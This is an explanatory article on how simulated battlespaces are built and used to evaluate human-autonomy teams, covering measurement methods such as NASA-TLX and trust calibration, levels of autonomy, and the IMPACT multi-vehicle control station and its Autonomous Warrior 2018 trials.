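# Simulated Battlespaces for Testing Teams of Humans and Autonomous Agents

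## What a simulated battlespace is and what is measured in it

A simulated battlespace is a computer model of a military mission, including the terrain and airspace, the vehicles, the enemy, the communications and the rules the forces must follow. Armed forces and research laboratories use these models to study how people work with autonomous vehicles and with agents, which are software that perceives its situation and acts towards a goal with some freedom to choose how. A human-autonomy team consists of one or more people and one or more agents who depend on each other to finish a shared task. Researchers turn the model into a testbed by adding operator stations, scripted missions and recording tools, so that they can repeat the same mission under controlled conditions.

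In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Schelble, Barron and colleagues (2020) counted 76 empirical articles on teams of humans and autonomous agents, and the number has grown since. According to *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025), most current work on collaboration between people and AI has military roots and involves tasks such as identifying targets, planning attacks and navigating. Researchers mostly want to know how many vehicles one person can direct and how much the software should decide without human approval.

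A trial in a base-defence mission might run like this. An operator sits in front of two screens, one showing a map of an airfield with four unmanned vehicles on it and the other showing the vehicles' camera feeds. When a figure crosses the perimeter fence, an agent detects the movement and proposes sending the nearest drone. The operator has to notice the proposal, judge whether the figure is an intruder or a lost farmer, and either approve the drone or pick another, while a radio message comes in about a truck at the gate. The computer records when the figure appeared, when the operator clicked, which vehicle went and whether the intruder reached the fuel store. Afterwards the operator rates how hard the work felt and how trustworthy the agent seemed, then repeats the mission with the agent on a different setting.

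*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky et al., 2022) describes an experiment with a similar structure. Each participant watched four simulated drones search for soldiers along several desert routes, then chose the route on which a friendly convoy would meet no enemy. The experiment is small and unusually easy to understand, so it is a good one to examine in detail.

### The parts of a testbed

Designing a simulated battlespace begins with the scenario, which sets who is where, what they will do, and when. Rebensky and colleagues wrote four five-minute missions, each with 11 friendly soldiers, 10 enemies and 3 neutral figures. They changed the safe route between missions so that nobody could learn it. A script like this gives every participant the same problem at the same point in the mission, which is the main advantage of a simulator over a field exercise. It also limits the enemy to reactions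 that its writer foresaw.

Vehicle and sensor models determine how fast a simulated drone flies, what it can see and how it fails. The four drones flew themselves and avoided collisions. They detected about 92% of the targets and labelled about 92% of those correctly, or two missed targets and two wrong labels per mission. The experimenters rotated these errors among the drones so that none looked worse than the rest. This kept the experiment controlled, but a real drone with a dirty lens would perform worse than the others, and its operator could learn to watch it more closely. Real sensor errors also tend to cluster in dust, at dusk or against a new kind of camouflage, and a fixed error rate doesn't reproduce this pattern.

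The agent can be real software that perceives the simulated world and makes decisions, in which case the experiment tests a product or a prototype. It can be a script, as with these drones, whose successes and mistakes the experimenters chose in advance. Or it can be a hidden person whom the participant believes to be a machine, which researchers call the Wizard of Oz method. This method lets a laboratory study an agent that nobody can build yet. But a person understands half-finished sentences and notices when a plan has stopped making sense, so the participant may be learning to work with a teammate more sensible than any software that will replace it. Readers have to check which kind of agent a study used. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) collected 57 papers with experiments on "human-AI teams", and four of them involved no AI at all.

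Operator stations range from a desk to a room. The drone experiment ran on a desktop computer with two monitors. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) put participants in a mock command centre with three 70-inch displays and a 55-inch touchscreen table. Each participant acted as mission commander and protected a political convoy.

Larger exercises also need a white cell, the staff who run the event and supply by hand whatever the simulation does not model. They may play a higher headquarters on the radio, or rule that a bridge has collapsed. Jei and colleagues needed only a modest version, in which they called the commander away at two fixed points in each mission to do an unrelated planning task, because real commanders get interrupted. They sent everyone back when the convoy reached the same spot on the map. White cells that improvise can make a mission richer, but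 two teams may then face different missions, and a difference in their scores may come from what the staff did.

The last component is the data log. *Building a Human-Machine Teaming Training Testbed* (Walsh, Halverson and colleagues, 2018) describes a design in which software automatically records speeds, headings and the timing of events, while human observers score behaviour that no algorithm captures well, such as whether a team followed its commander's intent. A replay station lets the crew review the mission afterwards. Automatic records are hard to dispute, but they cover only what someone thought to log. Observers notice more, but their own preferences influence their scores.

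There is no standard testbed. In *Defining a Research Testbed for Manned-Unmanned Teaming Research*, McCarthy and Asiala (2023) describe how their team asked researchers and military experts what they wanted, then reviewed 19 existing testbeds and found none that met the need. The two that ranked highest, both built inside the game Minecraft, could not host an artificial teammate. In *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed*, Perkins, Sevil and Johnson (2025) observe that most groups build their own simulation and seldom reuse anyone else's. Experiments with conflicting results therefore usually differ in the map, vehicles, screens and task as well as in the thing under test, so it is hard to tell which difference caused the conflict.

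### Live, virtual and constructive

Military users classify simulations by whether the people and equipment in them are real. In a live simulation, real people operate real equipment, as in a field exercise with blank ammunition. In a virtual one, real people operate simulated equipment, as in a flight simulator. In a constructive one, simulated people operate simulated equipment, and the human staff only give orders or watch.

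Most experiments mix live, virtual and constructive elements. The mission commander in the convoy study was a real person at a simulated command post, which is virtual, but the three drone operators under that commander's orders were computer models, which is constructive. Experiments can also include live equipment. A pilot in a real aircraft can see on radar an enemy formation that exists only in a computer on the ground, while a second pilot flies the same mission from a simulator. An air force can add forty simulated enemy fighters this way without owning any. According to Walsh and colleagues, mixed events cost less than purely live ones, have easier logistics and allow the scenario to be changed while it is running.

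Combining real and simulated elements causes problems where the two have to interact. A real camera cannot detect a simulated tank, so engineers have to insert the tank into the video or give its position directly to the vehicle's software. The second option skips the task of finding the tank, which is where autonomous vehicles often fail. The scheme also sorts by people and equipment, and an agent doesn't fit neatly into either category. The same flight software can steer a simulated aircraft one day and a real one the next, against simulated opponents on both days, so the label "live" alone does not specify which parts of the problem the software had to solve.

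### Levels of autonomy

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale of how much a machine does without human approval, which has ten levels. At level 1, the computer offers no help and the human does everything. At level 5, the computer picks an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level 7, it acts and then tells the human, and at level 10, it decides everything and ignores the human. Rebensky and colleagues stayed between levels 1 and 7 because they expected people to supervise military drones for the foreseeable future. All four of their conditions began with a drone photographing a soldier.

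| Condition | What the agent did next | What the operator had to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | Nothing | Choose friendly, enemy or neutral, and confirm |
| Advice | Suggested a label in a message | Choose a label and confirm |
| Consent | Filled in a label | Confirm the label, or change it and confirm |
| Veto | Filled in a label and confirmed it | Nothing, though the operator could reopen and correct the record |

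Participants labelled more targets correctly and reported less workload and stress under consent and veto than under manual and advice. Advice was hardly better than manual. Participants left more of the agents' wrong labels uncorrected under veto than in any other condition. They chose a dangerous convoy route four times in 41 missions under manual, never under advice, once under consent and twice under veto, but counts this small could easily differ in a second run.

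In the veto condition, an operator who did nothing would still have finished with correct labels on 22 of the 24 targets the drones found, because the agent had already confirmed them, whereas in the manual condition the same operator would have finished with none. The human-autonomy team's score therefore rose with the level of autonomy partly because it increasingly reflected the agent's own performance.

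One weakness of the scale is that it gives a single number to a system that does many things. Even in the "manual" condition, the drones flew themselves and took their own pictures; only the labelling was manual. The names of the conditions can also mislead. In Sheridan and Verplank's scheme, a human with a veto has a limited time to stop an action before it happens, but in this experiment the agent's label took effect at once, which is closer to level 7. To interpret a claim such as "veto worked well", the reader therefore needs to know which task the operator could veto, and when.

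The level of autonomy, fixed in the cases so far, can also change during a mission. Under adaptable autonomy the human changes it, and under adaptive autonomy the system does, based on a rule or a measurement of the human or the mission. Rebensky and colleagues suggest that a future system might switch between advice and consent as workload rises and falls. That system would be adaptable if the operator made the switch, and adaptive if the software made it after counting the unanswered messages in the queue.

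Mullins and Fiore (2025), in *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, studied a system near the adaptable end. US soldiers crewed simulated combat vehicles, some of them robotic. Software alerted the crews when a change of tasks might help, or when the commander might call a play (a named package of vehicle behaviour that an operator starts with one command). The crew then decided who did what. The convoy study had an adaptive aid that used an eye-tracker to follow the commander's gaze. If a drone was lost or the convoy entered a threat zone and the commander failed to notice within three seconds, the aid displayed a warning and made the relevant part of the display change colour or blink. The aid changed the help on the screen but not who had authority over the drones. Adaptive autonomy needs the same kind of trigger, however.

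An adaptable system can fail because an overloaded person has to make the extra decision to hand over a task. An adaptive system can fail by taking a task away while the person is coping, or by giving it back when they don't expect it.

### What experimenters measure

Experiments on how much an agent should reveal about its reasoning usually measure operator performance, response time, workload, situation awareness, trust and the system's usability, according to a review by DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation. Researchers often record physiological signals and team speech as well. None of these directly measures whether the team would do well in a war.

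Mission scores depend on someone's choice of what to count and how to weight it, even though they look like the most objective measure. Mullins and Fiore measured team performance by total mission time, reasoning that a delay in any one role holds up everyone else. That is sensible for coordination, but a crew would also score better by hurrying past a threat it should have dealt with.

Response time is easy to record, but it means little without the error rate, because a fast answer may be a careless one. It also depends on whether timing starts when an intruder appears or when the agent raises an alert, since only the first includes the time the agent took to detect the intruder. Perkins and colleagues single out two related times that limit how many agents one person can run: how long the person spends on each agent, and how long the agent can then work alone. If a robot needs 10 seconds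 of instruction and can then work usefully for 50, one person could in principle keep six of them busy. This works only if the robots don't all need help at once, which they might in an ambush.

For workload, meaning how much of a person's mental and physical capacity the task takes up, the standard instrument is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After a trial the participant rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Many researchers simply average the six ratings:

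workload = (mental + physical + time + performance + effort + frustration) / 6

An average workload score can hide changes in its components. If an agent lowers mental demand by five points and raises frustration by five, the average stays the same even though the operator's job has changed. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) provides a milder example. Participants steered a simulated flock of robots either directly or through a helper robot that herded the others. The average on a 21-point scale was 11.87 with direct control and 9.66 with the helper. Mental demand and effort probably fell while time pressure stayed about the same, since both versions had the same time limit, but the average alone cannot confirm this.

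Ratings also depend on what came before. In one experiment in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), participants handled a number of drones that changed from one short episode to the next. After the number went down, they generally rated the work as no easier, and sometimes as harder, than when it had not changed. The effect was modest, but it suggests that a rating doesn't measure the current workload alone. Ratings are hard to compare between people too. In *Workload Distribution Across Varying Assistance Levels in Simulated Mission Drives* (2025), six participants shared a simulated three-car convoy, and drivers and lookouts had different baselines before any assistance was introduced because their jobs differed.

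Test pilots often use the Bedford scale instead. The person answers yes-or-no questions (could you complete the task, was the workload tolerable, was it satisfactory without reduction?) that lead to a single rating from 1 to 10 for how much spare capacity they had left. The scale is quick enough to use in a cockpit. But the ratings are ranks, and the gap between 3 and 4 may not equal the gap between 8 and 9, so an average of Bedford ratings may be misleading. A single rating also doesn't show where the workload came from.

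Low workload is in any case an odd thing to want for its own sake, since an operator who has stopped paying attention has very little of it. Mullins and Fiore tried to deal with this by combining two measures. They put performance and workload on a common standardised scale and subtracted:

cognitive efficiency = standardised performance − standardised workload

The 28 soldiers scored about half a standard deviation higher on the index in missions with the decision aid than in missions without it. The commanders gained much less than the drivers and gunners, probably because they still had to judge each suggestion before passing it on. The index doesn't distinguish between a crew that fights better and one that fights exactly as before but finds the work easier, a difference that would matter a good deal to a commander in the field.

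Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Experimenters test it with questions called probes. Commonly, they freeze the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask, for example, where the nearest enemy vehicle is and where it will be in two minutes. They can then check the answers against the simulation log. However, the freeze interrupts the mission, and after the first one participants start to memorise whatever they expect to be asked about next. Asking questions while the mission runs avoids the freeze but gives participants an extra task. An easier method is to ask people afterwards how aware they felt, but someone who never saw an intruder does not know they missed it and may report excellent awareness.

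The gap between what people say and what they do is largest for trust. The aim is calibrated trust, which is reliance that matches how reliable the machine is in that situation, so a higher trust score is no improvement if the agent is not reliable enough to justify it. Rebensky and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust and also counted how often they took photographs by hand, as a sign that they doubted the drones. The ratings did not differ reliably between the four conditions, but the number of photographs did, and it was highest in the advice condition. However, the overall test combining the two measures narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

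The photograph count mixes distrust with workload, because taking a photograph needs time as well as doubt, and operators in the manual condition had less time to spare. It therefore doesn't establish that behaviour reveals distrust that questionnaires miss. The researchers also removed six participants whose trust ratings or photograph counts were far from the average, which reduced the differences they were looking for. A better test of calibration is whether people step in when the agent is wrong and leave it alone when it is right. By that test, the uncorrected labels under veto suggest that people relied on the agent too much, but the evidence is weak because each mission had only two wrong labels.

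Physiological signals such as heart rate, pupil size, brain activity and gaze can be recorded continuously and do not depend on anyone's memory, but they are hard to interpret. In the convoy study, participants who looked longer and more often at critical areas of the display tended to do worse. A long look can mean close attention or confusion, and eye-tracking data does not distinguish the two. Sensors also fail, and data from the aided mission is missing for two of the 25 participants because the device would not calibrate. More data will be lost in vehicles than at a laboratory desk, because crews wear helmets and the vehicle vibrates.

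Team communication is the remaining source of measurements. Mullins and Fiore gave each soldier a microphone, transcribed the speech with software and counted words in several categories. With the decision aid, the soldiers used more words related to reasoning and a more positive tone, but there was no reliable change in their use of words about what they saw and heard. These counts are easy to collect and provide information about the team that mission time does not. But silence is hard to interpret. A good crew in a hurry may say almost nothing because each member already knows what the others need, but a crew can also go quiet because its teamwork has collapsed.

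### Realism of equipment and realism of thinking

People who build simulators distinguish physical fidelity from fidelity to the mental demands of the task, often called cognitive fidelity. A cockpit with real switches, correct engine noise and a moving floor has high physical fidelity. A task has cognitive fidelity if people must weigh the same kinds of information under the same kinds of pressure as in the real job. Either can exist without the other. For example, a replica of a command post has little cognitive fidelity if an event happens only once every ten minutes and the right response is always obvious.

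At the opposite extreme, Perkins and colleagues built an escape room on a flat map, where a person sends robots, shown as coloured circles, to find keys and open doors. It does not look like a battle, but it keeps three features that they regard as essential to real teamwork: tasks that break down into further tasks, agents whose work depends on each other's, and a time limit too short for handling one agent at a time. In the first version, the robots moved in straight lines at a known speed, so the researchers could calculate exactly how long each one would work alone. The second version added walls, traffic and blocked paths, so they had to estimate part of what they had previously calculated. In most testbeds, adding realism makes exact measurement harder, and these two versions show this unusually clearly.

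The kind of fidelity that matters depends on the question. An abstract map may be enough to find out whether people lose track of eight agents sooner than they lose track of four, but it cannot show whether a soldier in gloves can press the right button in a moving vehicle, or whether a grainy camera picture is clear enough to tell a rifle from a shovel. The experts whom McCarthy and Asiala surveyed wanted complexity, fidelity and interdependence together, because they doubted that results would otherwise carry over to the field. This is a reasonable belief about transfer, the degree to which a result from simulation holds in live trials or operations, but only a comparison with the field can test it.

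### Four questions for any result

Four questions help to judge how far a result from a simulator should travel:

- Was the comparison fair?
- Were the participants like the real users?
- Were the hard parts of war present?
- Did anyone check the result live?

People improve with practice, so a fair comparison has to account for the advantage of whichever system they use last. Rebensky and colleagues rotated the order of their four conditions, and Jei and colleagues had half of their participants start with the aid and half without it. Smaller differences between conditions, such as wording, are easier to overlook. In the drone experiment, the agent said under advice that it "thinks" a soldier is an enemy, and under consent that it had "marked" him as one. The researchers suspect that the wording caused some of the extra doubt under advice. Experimenters also learn little about autonomy if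 they compare a new system with an old interface that nobody had tuned, or give the new system's users an extra hour of training. Walsh and colleagues note that people and machines sometimes do better separately than as a team, so the comparison should include the human alone and the software alone wherever the task allows it.

Participants differ from users in ways that can bias a result in either direction. More than half of the people in the drone experiment had never used an unmanned aircraft, and training consisted of about ten minutes of slides and one three-minute practice mission. Trained operators might catch more of the agent's errors, but they might also have habits that a new interface disrupts. Jei and colleagues recruited officer cadets and student veterans with an average age of 22, who know military vocabulary but do not command missions like the one in the scenario. Mullins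 and Fiore used serving soldiers, a better match, but only two teams of 14. The decision aid helped one team far more than the other, which Mullins and Fiore connect with how well the members already knew each other. With only two teams, any other difference between them could explain the result equally well.

War is difficult partly because the enemy uses jamming, decoys and attacks on vehicles, and partly because of fatigue, fear and equipment failure. Simulations tend to include the difficulties that are easy to program. The convoy scenario had drones that the enemy could destroy and communication links that could fail, which is more than many experiments offer, but sessions lasted three hours at most and nobody was in danger. Harder conditions can change which factors matter as well as lower the scores. For example, an agent that seems unimportant on a quiet mission may determine the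 outcome of a busy one, or the reverse. *An Approach to Modeling Simulated Military Human-agent Teaming* (Hidalgo, 2020) reanalysed four simulated military experiments to find what best predicted operators' success at detecting targets, and concluded that any such ranking must account for task difficulty.

Flight trials can include some of these conditions. The US defence research agency DARPA did this in its CODE programme, where one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, in some trials with communications down and no GPS. *GURU* (2026) contrasts this with the normal practice DARPA described at the time, which was at least one operator for every unmanned aircraft. We can learn very little about that commander's job from a simulator in which every message arrives.

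In a strong live check, similar crews do the same task in the simulator and in the field, and researchers take the same measurements in both. More often, a system does well in simulation, a later version appears at an exercise, and its sponsors report that the exercise was a success. This weaker check shows that the equipment can work, but not that the workload or trust ratings from the laboratory were right. Accreditation, an official decision that a simulation is good enough for one stated use, also does not carry over to a different use. Human factors can be measured in the field, though. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) assessed trust among crews of manned vehicles who worked with armed robotic ones in live-fire gunnery and training exercises at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Live gunnery uses real ammunition,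 which no simulator can offer, but the targets do not return fire.

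## IMPACT: one operator directing a dozen vehicles, in simulation and at a live trial

IMPACT is a control station from the US Air Force Research Laboratory that lets one person direct a group of unmanned vehicles in the air, on the ground and on the water. The name stands for Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies, and "UxV" means an unmanned vehicle of any type. Its standard mission is base defence, in which the operator sends vehicles to look at alarms and suspicious movements and answers questions from a commander. Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, concluded from their evaluations that operators could manage a dozen simulated vehicles effectively.

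Having one operator direct a dozen vehicles was ambitious for the time. Smith and Biggs (2018) wrote in *Securing interoperable and integrated command and control of unmanned systems* that a warship using several unmanned vehicles would then have needed several operators for each one. The Royal Navy hoped that such vehicles would let one ship do the work of several, but a ship gains little if every new vehicle needs its own crew. In 2018 the United States and four allies ran an extended version of IMPACT in Australia with both real and simulated vehicles, so there is some live evidence as well as the laboratory results.

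### One play, from alarm to arrival

Operators direct the vehicles mainly by calling plays. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) traces this method to a 2004 paper by Christopher Miller and others on a "playbook" for unmanned aircraft. The idea comes from team sports, where a captain calls out a word or two and every player knows where to run.

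Suppose a chat message reports an alarm at a fuel store. The message creates a task in a window called the Task Manager, which sorts open tasks by priority. The operator reads the message, decides the building should be checked from the air, and calls the play for air surveillance. An agent compares the available vehicles on travel time, fuel use and other factors, and recommends one. A planning algorithm finds the best route to the building that avoids no-fly zones. The operator checks the vehicle and the route, changes them if necessary, and starts the play. A monitoring program then follows the play's progress and alerts the operator if, for instance, the drone will arrive late. Meanwhile, the operator can turn to the next message.

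The operator in this sequence decides whether to respond to the alarm, how to respond, and whether to accept the proposed plan. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation, the decision to respond is close to level 1, the choice of vehicle is at about level 5, and the flying is much higher.

The agent's recommendation can only reflect the factors its designers gave it. One drone might be two minutes from the fuel store with 15 minutes of fuel left, while another is four minutes away and can stay for two hours. The first is the better choice if the alarm turns out to be a stray dog, but the second may be better if it is the start of an attack. The operator might have heard something on the radio that settles which one to send, and the approval step exists for such cases. That step is useful only if the operator has time to think about the plan before clicking. A wrong play is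 also a risk, since the software will carry it out as efficiently as a right one.

Calling plays changes what limits the operator. When a person steers or instructs each vehicle separately, the load grows with the number of vehicles. With plays it grows mainly with the number of events that need a decision. Twelve vehicles on quiet patrol may take less attention than three vehicles at three simultaneous emergencies. The number of vehicles under one operator is the figure that sponsors and news reports like to quote, but it says rather little about how hard the operator's job was. (The DARPA programme OFFSET later applied plays to whole swarms, where the number of vehicles matters even less.)

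### The software underneath

IMPACT runs on Fusion, a software framework that the same laboratory developed as a testbed for human-autonomy teams. According to *Fusion Framework* (Rowe, Spriggs and colleagues, 2018), the motive was that many automated systems disappoint because operators reject them. The paper gives three reasons for this rejection: operators cannot see how the system reasons, cannot redirect it when it reaches the limits of its competence, and do not know how it will behave when a lot is at stake. It calls the corresponding qualities observability, directability and predictability. The experts at the Australian trial later rated the allied version of IMPACT on all three.

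Fusion is built in layers. The bottom layer holds general building blocks, such as the map, the chat window and the vehicle symbol, and each project adds modules that replace or extend them. This helps, for example, when a project wants its own design for the vehicle symbol, as most do. The symbol appears on the map, in notifications, in the status display and in the tools for giving orders, and in ordinary software a programmer would have to find and replace it in each place.

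A common framework helps the experiments as well as the programmers, because a laboratory can change one display or one agent while keeping the map, vehicles and mission the same. Its results are then easier to compare than those from unrelated testbeds. Most of the benefit stays within the laboratory, though, unless other groups adopt the framework too.

The designers also wanted Fusion to record the state of every component about 30 times a second and to make the record available during the mission. An operator or experimenter could then check what the screen showed at the moment of a bad decision. Unlike a questionnaire, the record could show whether a warning was visible when the operator missed it, though not whether the operator read it.

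Rowe and colleagues class IMPACT as "autonomy at rest", meaning software that plans and advises, rather than "autonomy in motion", meaning machines that act in the physical world. Simulated trials of IMPACT can therefore test delegation, planning and the operator's grasp of the mission, but not whether a ground robot can cross a ditch or a drone's camera can pick out a man under a tree. Those abilities depend on technology that is assumed to work in the simulation.

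### Who hands out the work

Real base defence would probably involve more than one operator, and some of them might be software. Elizabeth Frost, a researcher at the Air Force laboratory, and colleagues used the IMPACT station to study how two such operators should divide their work. Of the 24 participants, 12 worked with a human teammate and 12 with an autonomous one, and each teammate had a separate set of vehicles.

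The experiment compared two ways of organising the pair. In the operator-driven structure, the participant supervised the teammate and decided what it should do. In the role-driven structure, each member's role determined their tasks. Every participant completed four 30-minute trials, which covered both structures and both low and high mission complexity.

Teams did better on every performance measure with the role-driven structure, and participants reported less workload. Part of this gain follows from the design, because fixed roles spare the supervisor from deciding who should do each task, passing it on, and remembering having done so. The result is still useful, because many designers assume that a human should assign each of the machine's jobs, and the experiment shows that this kind of control increases workload and worsens performance.

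Fixed roles work as long as tasks arrive in roughly the proportions the designer expected, but other proportions may not come up in a scripted mission. If one member is responsible for the perimeter and the other for the harbour, and the enemy attacks only the harbour, the harbour member is overwhelmed while the other has little to do. An enemy who understood the roles would have a reason to attack this way. A supervisor could reassign some of the work. The Task Manager did let teammates trade parts of a task, which reduces the problem, but somebody must notice the imbalance first.

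Team performance did not differ between the human and the autonomous teammates, but the experiment was too small to show that the software was as good as a person. Each participant had only one kind of teammate, so this comparison was between two groups of 12. With groups of that size, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, around 1.2 standard deviations. The comparison between the two structures was much more sensitive because all 24 participants experienced both and served as their own controls.

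Teams that included a machine scored about as well as all-human teams, but members of all-human teams communicated more, and participants rated human teammates as more trustworthy and more reliable. The machine's reliability rating may have been too low. Or participants may have noticed its errors and corrected them before they affected the score, in which case the rating was accurate and the team score did not reflect the machine's faults. To tell which explanation is right, an experimenter would have to count each teammate's own errors and the participant's corrections.

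The design also had no condition in which the operator worked alone. The experiment therefore compared two ways of working with a teammate without testing whether the benefit of having either kind of teammate outweighed the effort of coordinating with it.

Participants also rated the Task Manager on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave it 4.38 for overall look and feel, 4.46 for putting tasks in the right order of priority, 4.42 for making the next steps clear and 4.04 for its icons. In their comments, however, they described problems with the coordination that the Task Manager was supposed to support. They said they had to open a separate window to see a task's progress, could not easily tell which play belonged to which task, and could not see at a glance who was doing what.

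Frost and colleagues redesigned it in response to the complaints. A bar under each icon now fills up as parts of a task are finished, a task and its plays have the same colour, and separate columns show "mine", "shared" and, on request, each teammate's work. They planned to test the new version against the old one. The changes are sensible, but no one has yet measured whether they help.

### When the agent recommends the wrong plan

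The approval step in a play protects the mission only if operators can recognise a bad recommendation. One way to help them is to make the agent show more of its reasoning, which researchers call transparency. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, set out the model that the IMPACT studies tested. It has three levels, which correspond to the three parts of situation awareness:

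- Level 1 covers what the agent is doing or proposing, and its goal.
- Level 2 adds the agent's reasons, including the constraints it considered.
- Level 3 adds what the agent expects to happen and how uncertain it is.

For the alarm at the fuel store, a level 1 display might show only the proposed drone and its route. Level 2 could add that it is the closest drone with a night camera and that the route avoids the runway. Level 3 would add that the drone should arrive in three minutes, and that this estimate is uncertain because of the wind.

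Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants acted as the operator of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For every mission, an agent offered two plans and recommended plan A over plan B. Each participant did eight missions at each level of transparency, and plan B was better in three of the eight. In those three, the agent was wrong because its recommendation did not reflect outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

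The design separates two skills that a simple score would mix up. The experimenters could calculate

correct acceptance = (times the participant chose A when A was better) / 5

correct rejection = (times the participant chose B when B was better) / 3

for each block of eight missions. A participant who approved every recommendation without reading it would choose the right plan in five missions out of eight, or 62.5%, which doesn't look disastrous. The two rates expose the strategy at once, since correct acceptance would be 100% and correct rejection zero. A suspicious participant who always chose plan B would have the opposite pattern. Someone with calibrated trust would score high on both. If a new display raises acceptance and lowers rejection, it has made people more compliant and no wiser.

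In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, participants performed better as transparency increased, and they also trusted the agent more and found it more usable. Neither response time nor workload rose, although one would expect them to because explanations take time to read. For that reason, *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) examined both measures alongside trust calibration in a related base-defence task.

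The agent was wrong equally often at every level, so its plans did not become more trustworthy as participants' trust increased. Participants could still reasonably rely more on an agent whose mistakes were easier to catch, but a persuasive explanation can also increase trust in a bad plan. Trust ratings would rise in both cases, so the choices between A and B are much better evidence than the ratings.

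The agent's errors were also of a kind that transparency helps people catch. The participants had information that the agent lacked, and when the agent lists its reasons, a missing one is easier to spot. For example, if the commander has asked for a quiet approach and the agent lists only speed as a reason, the operator can see the mismatch. Transparency would help much less if the agent's own data were false. If an enemy jammed a drone's navigation so that it reported the wrong position, the agent would give a clear, well-argued recommendation based on that position, and the operator would have nothing to check it against.

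Finally, people learn to check an agent that is wrong in three cases out of eight. Experimenters choose high error rates because, if the agent failed once in 50 missions, a participant would need about 150 missions to see three failures. An agent in service would presumably be much more reliable, so its operators would have far less practice in rejecting plans. The studies support showing operators the agent's reasons and uncertainty, but they cannot establish whether operators would still read them after six months of good recommendations.

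### Autonomous Warrior 2018

In November 2018, AIM, the allied version of IMPACT, ran at Jervis Bay on Australia's east coast as part of an event named Autonomous Warrior. SLDinfo's *Autonomous Warrior 2018* (2019) describes an industry exhibition, a set of multinational scientific trials, and exercises in which the Australian navy and army used autonomous equipment they already had in service. The scientific trials were nicknamed "Wizard of Aus", a pun on Australia that is unrelated to the Wizard of Oz method. Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States took part. Their aim, according to Dstl's *Defence Science and Technology Laboratory participates in the latest unmanned systems military exercise* (2018), was to command a mixed fleet of air, ground, surface and underwater vehicles.

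The teams had practised in simulation for at least a year. Smith and Biggs describe a large simulated event in Britain in autumn 2017 and another in May and June 2018, shortly before the British equipment left for Australia. At these events, engineers connected IMPACT to the Royal Navy's experimental control system and added COMPACT, a program that automatically checks whether a proposed plan complies with policy. Smith and Biggs valued simulation as preparation and as a way to run scenarios that would be impractical in a live trial. In one scenario, a warship escorted merchant ships through a narrow strait, with fast attack craft, pirates, a possible truck-launched missile and the local fishing fleet all present.

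Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues (2019) report the results in *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018*. More than 100 scientists took part, and AIM combined 22 components from 14 organisations. One component was a narrator, an on-screen human figure that briefed the operator, answered questions and explained recommendations. Another suggested where to search for threats, partly by running its own simulations of how a threat might behave. A simulated trial could overstate how well this component works if the scripted enemies behaved as its model assumed. A third component calculated performance measures during the mission and replayed events afterwards.

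At the event, a single operator managed 17 unmanned vehicles. Six were live, including air, sea and ground vehicles, and the other 11 were simulated. Simulated vehicles don't run out of battery, lose propellers or need to be pulled out of the water. The count of one operator also leaves out everyone who prepared, launched, recovered and repaired the live vehicles. It is reasonable to study only the person at the console, but a navy that wants to use fewer sailors has to count the others too.

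The organisers ran two series of trials, and they differed in much more than whether the vehicles were real.

| | Live trials | Simulated trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of trials | 6 | 7 |
| Mission | Three separate cases: counter-smuggling, protection of a unit, attack on a base | One-hour mission with elements of all three cases, 4 types of event and 35 tasks |
| At the controls | An operator experienced with AIM | The military experts |
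| The seven military experts | Watched, commented and rated the system | Ran the system and supplied performance data and ratings |

Pongracic and colleagues report combined results for the two series. On average, teams completed more than 92% of the mission. Responses to intruders took 100.5 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of about 28 seconds. Answers to the commander's questions were more than 95% accurate and took 69 seconds on average. The standard deviation of 45 seconds suggests that most answers came fairly quickly and a few took minutes. The experts rated situation awareness as high overall. They attributed the workload to time pressure and mental effort and considered it acceptable, although operators dropped some lower-value tasks.

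These are decent numbers, but they would be more informative if a second group had done the same missions with conventional controls. Whether 100 seconds is quick depends on how far out the sensors detect a boat, which at 30 knots covers about a mile in that time. All seven experts agreed that AIM could shorten response times to new events. They may well be right, since a computer can put together a play faster than a person can, but this was their professional opinion, and no one had measured the improvement.

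The pace of the simulated mission helps to explain the dropped tasks. Thirty-five tasks in an hour means a new one every 103 seconds on average, which is about the average time operators took to respond to an intruder. By the time an operator had dealt with one intruder, another task would typically be waiting, and tasks that arrived in a cluster would have formed a queue. If all tasks counted equally, a completion rate of 92% would leave about three of the 35 undone. Whether that is acceptable depends on which tasks were dropped. Dropping a routine patrol to deal with a smuggler is good judgement, but an operator might also score highly after dropping a task that mattered more.

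As designed, the two series cannot show whether simulation predicts live performance. If the live trials had gone better, the reason could have been the operator's experience, easier missions, or real vehicles being less trouble than people fear. Equal scores would also be ambiguous, because real vehicles could have made the job harder while the operator's experience made up for it. With seven experts, six live trials and one practised operator, no statistical correction could separate these explanations.

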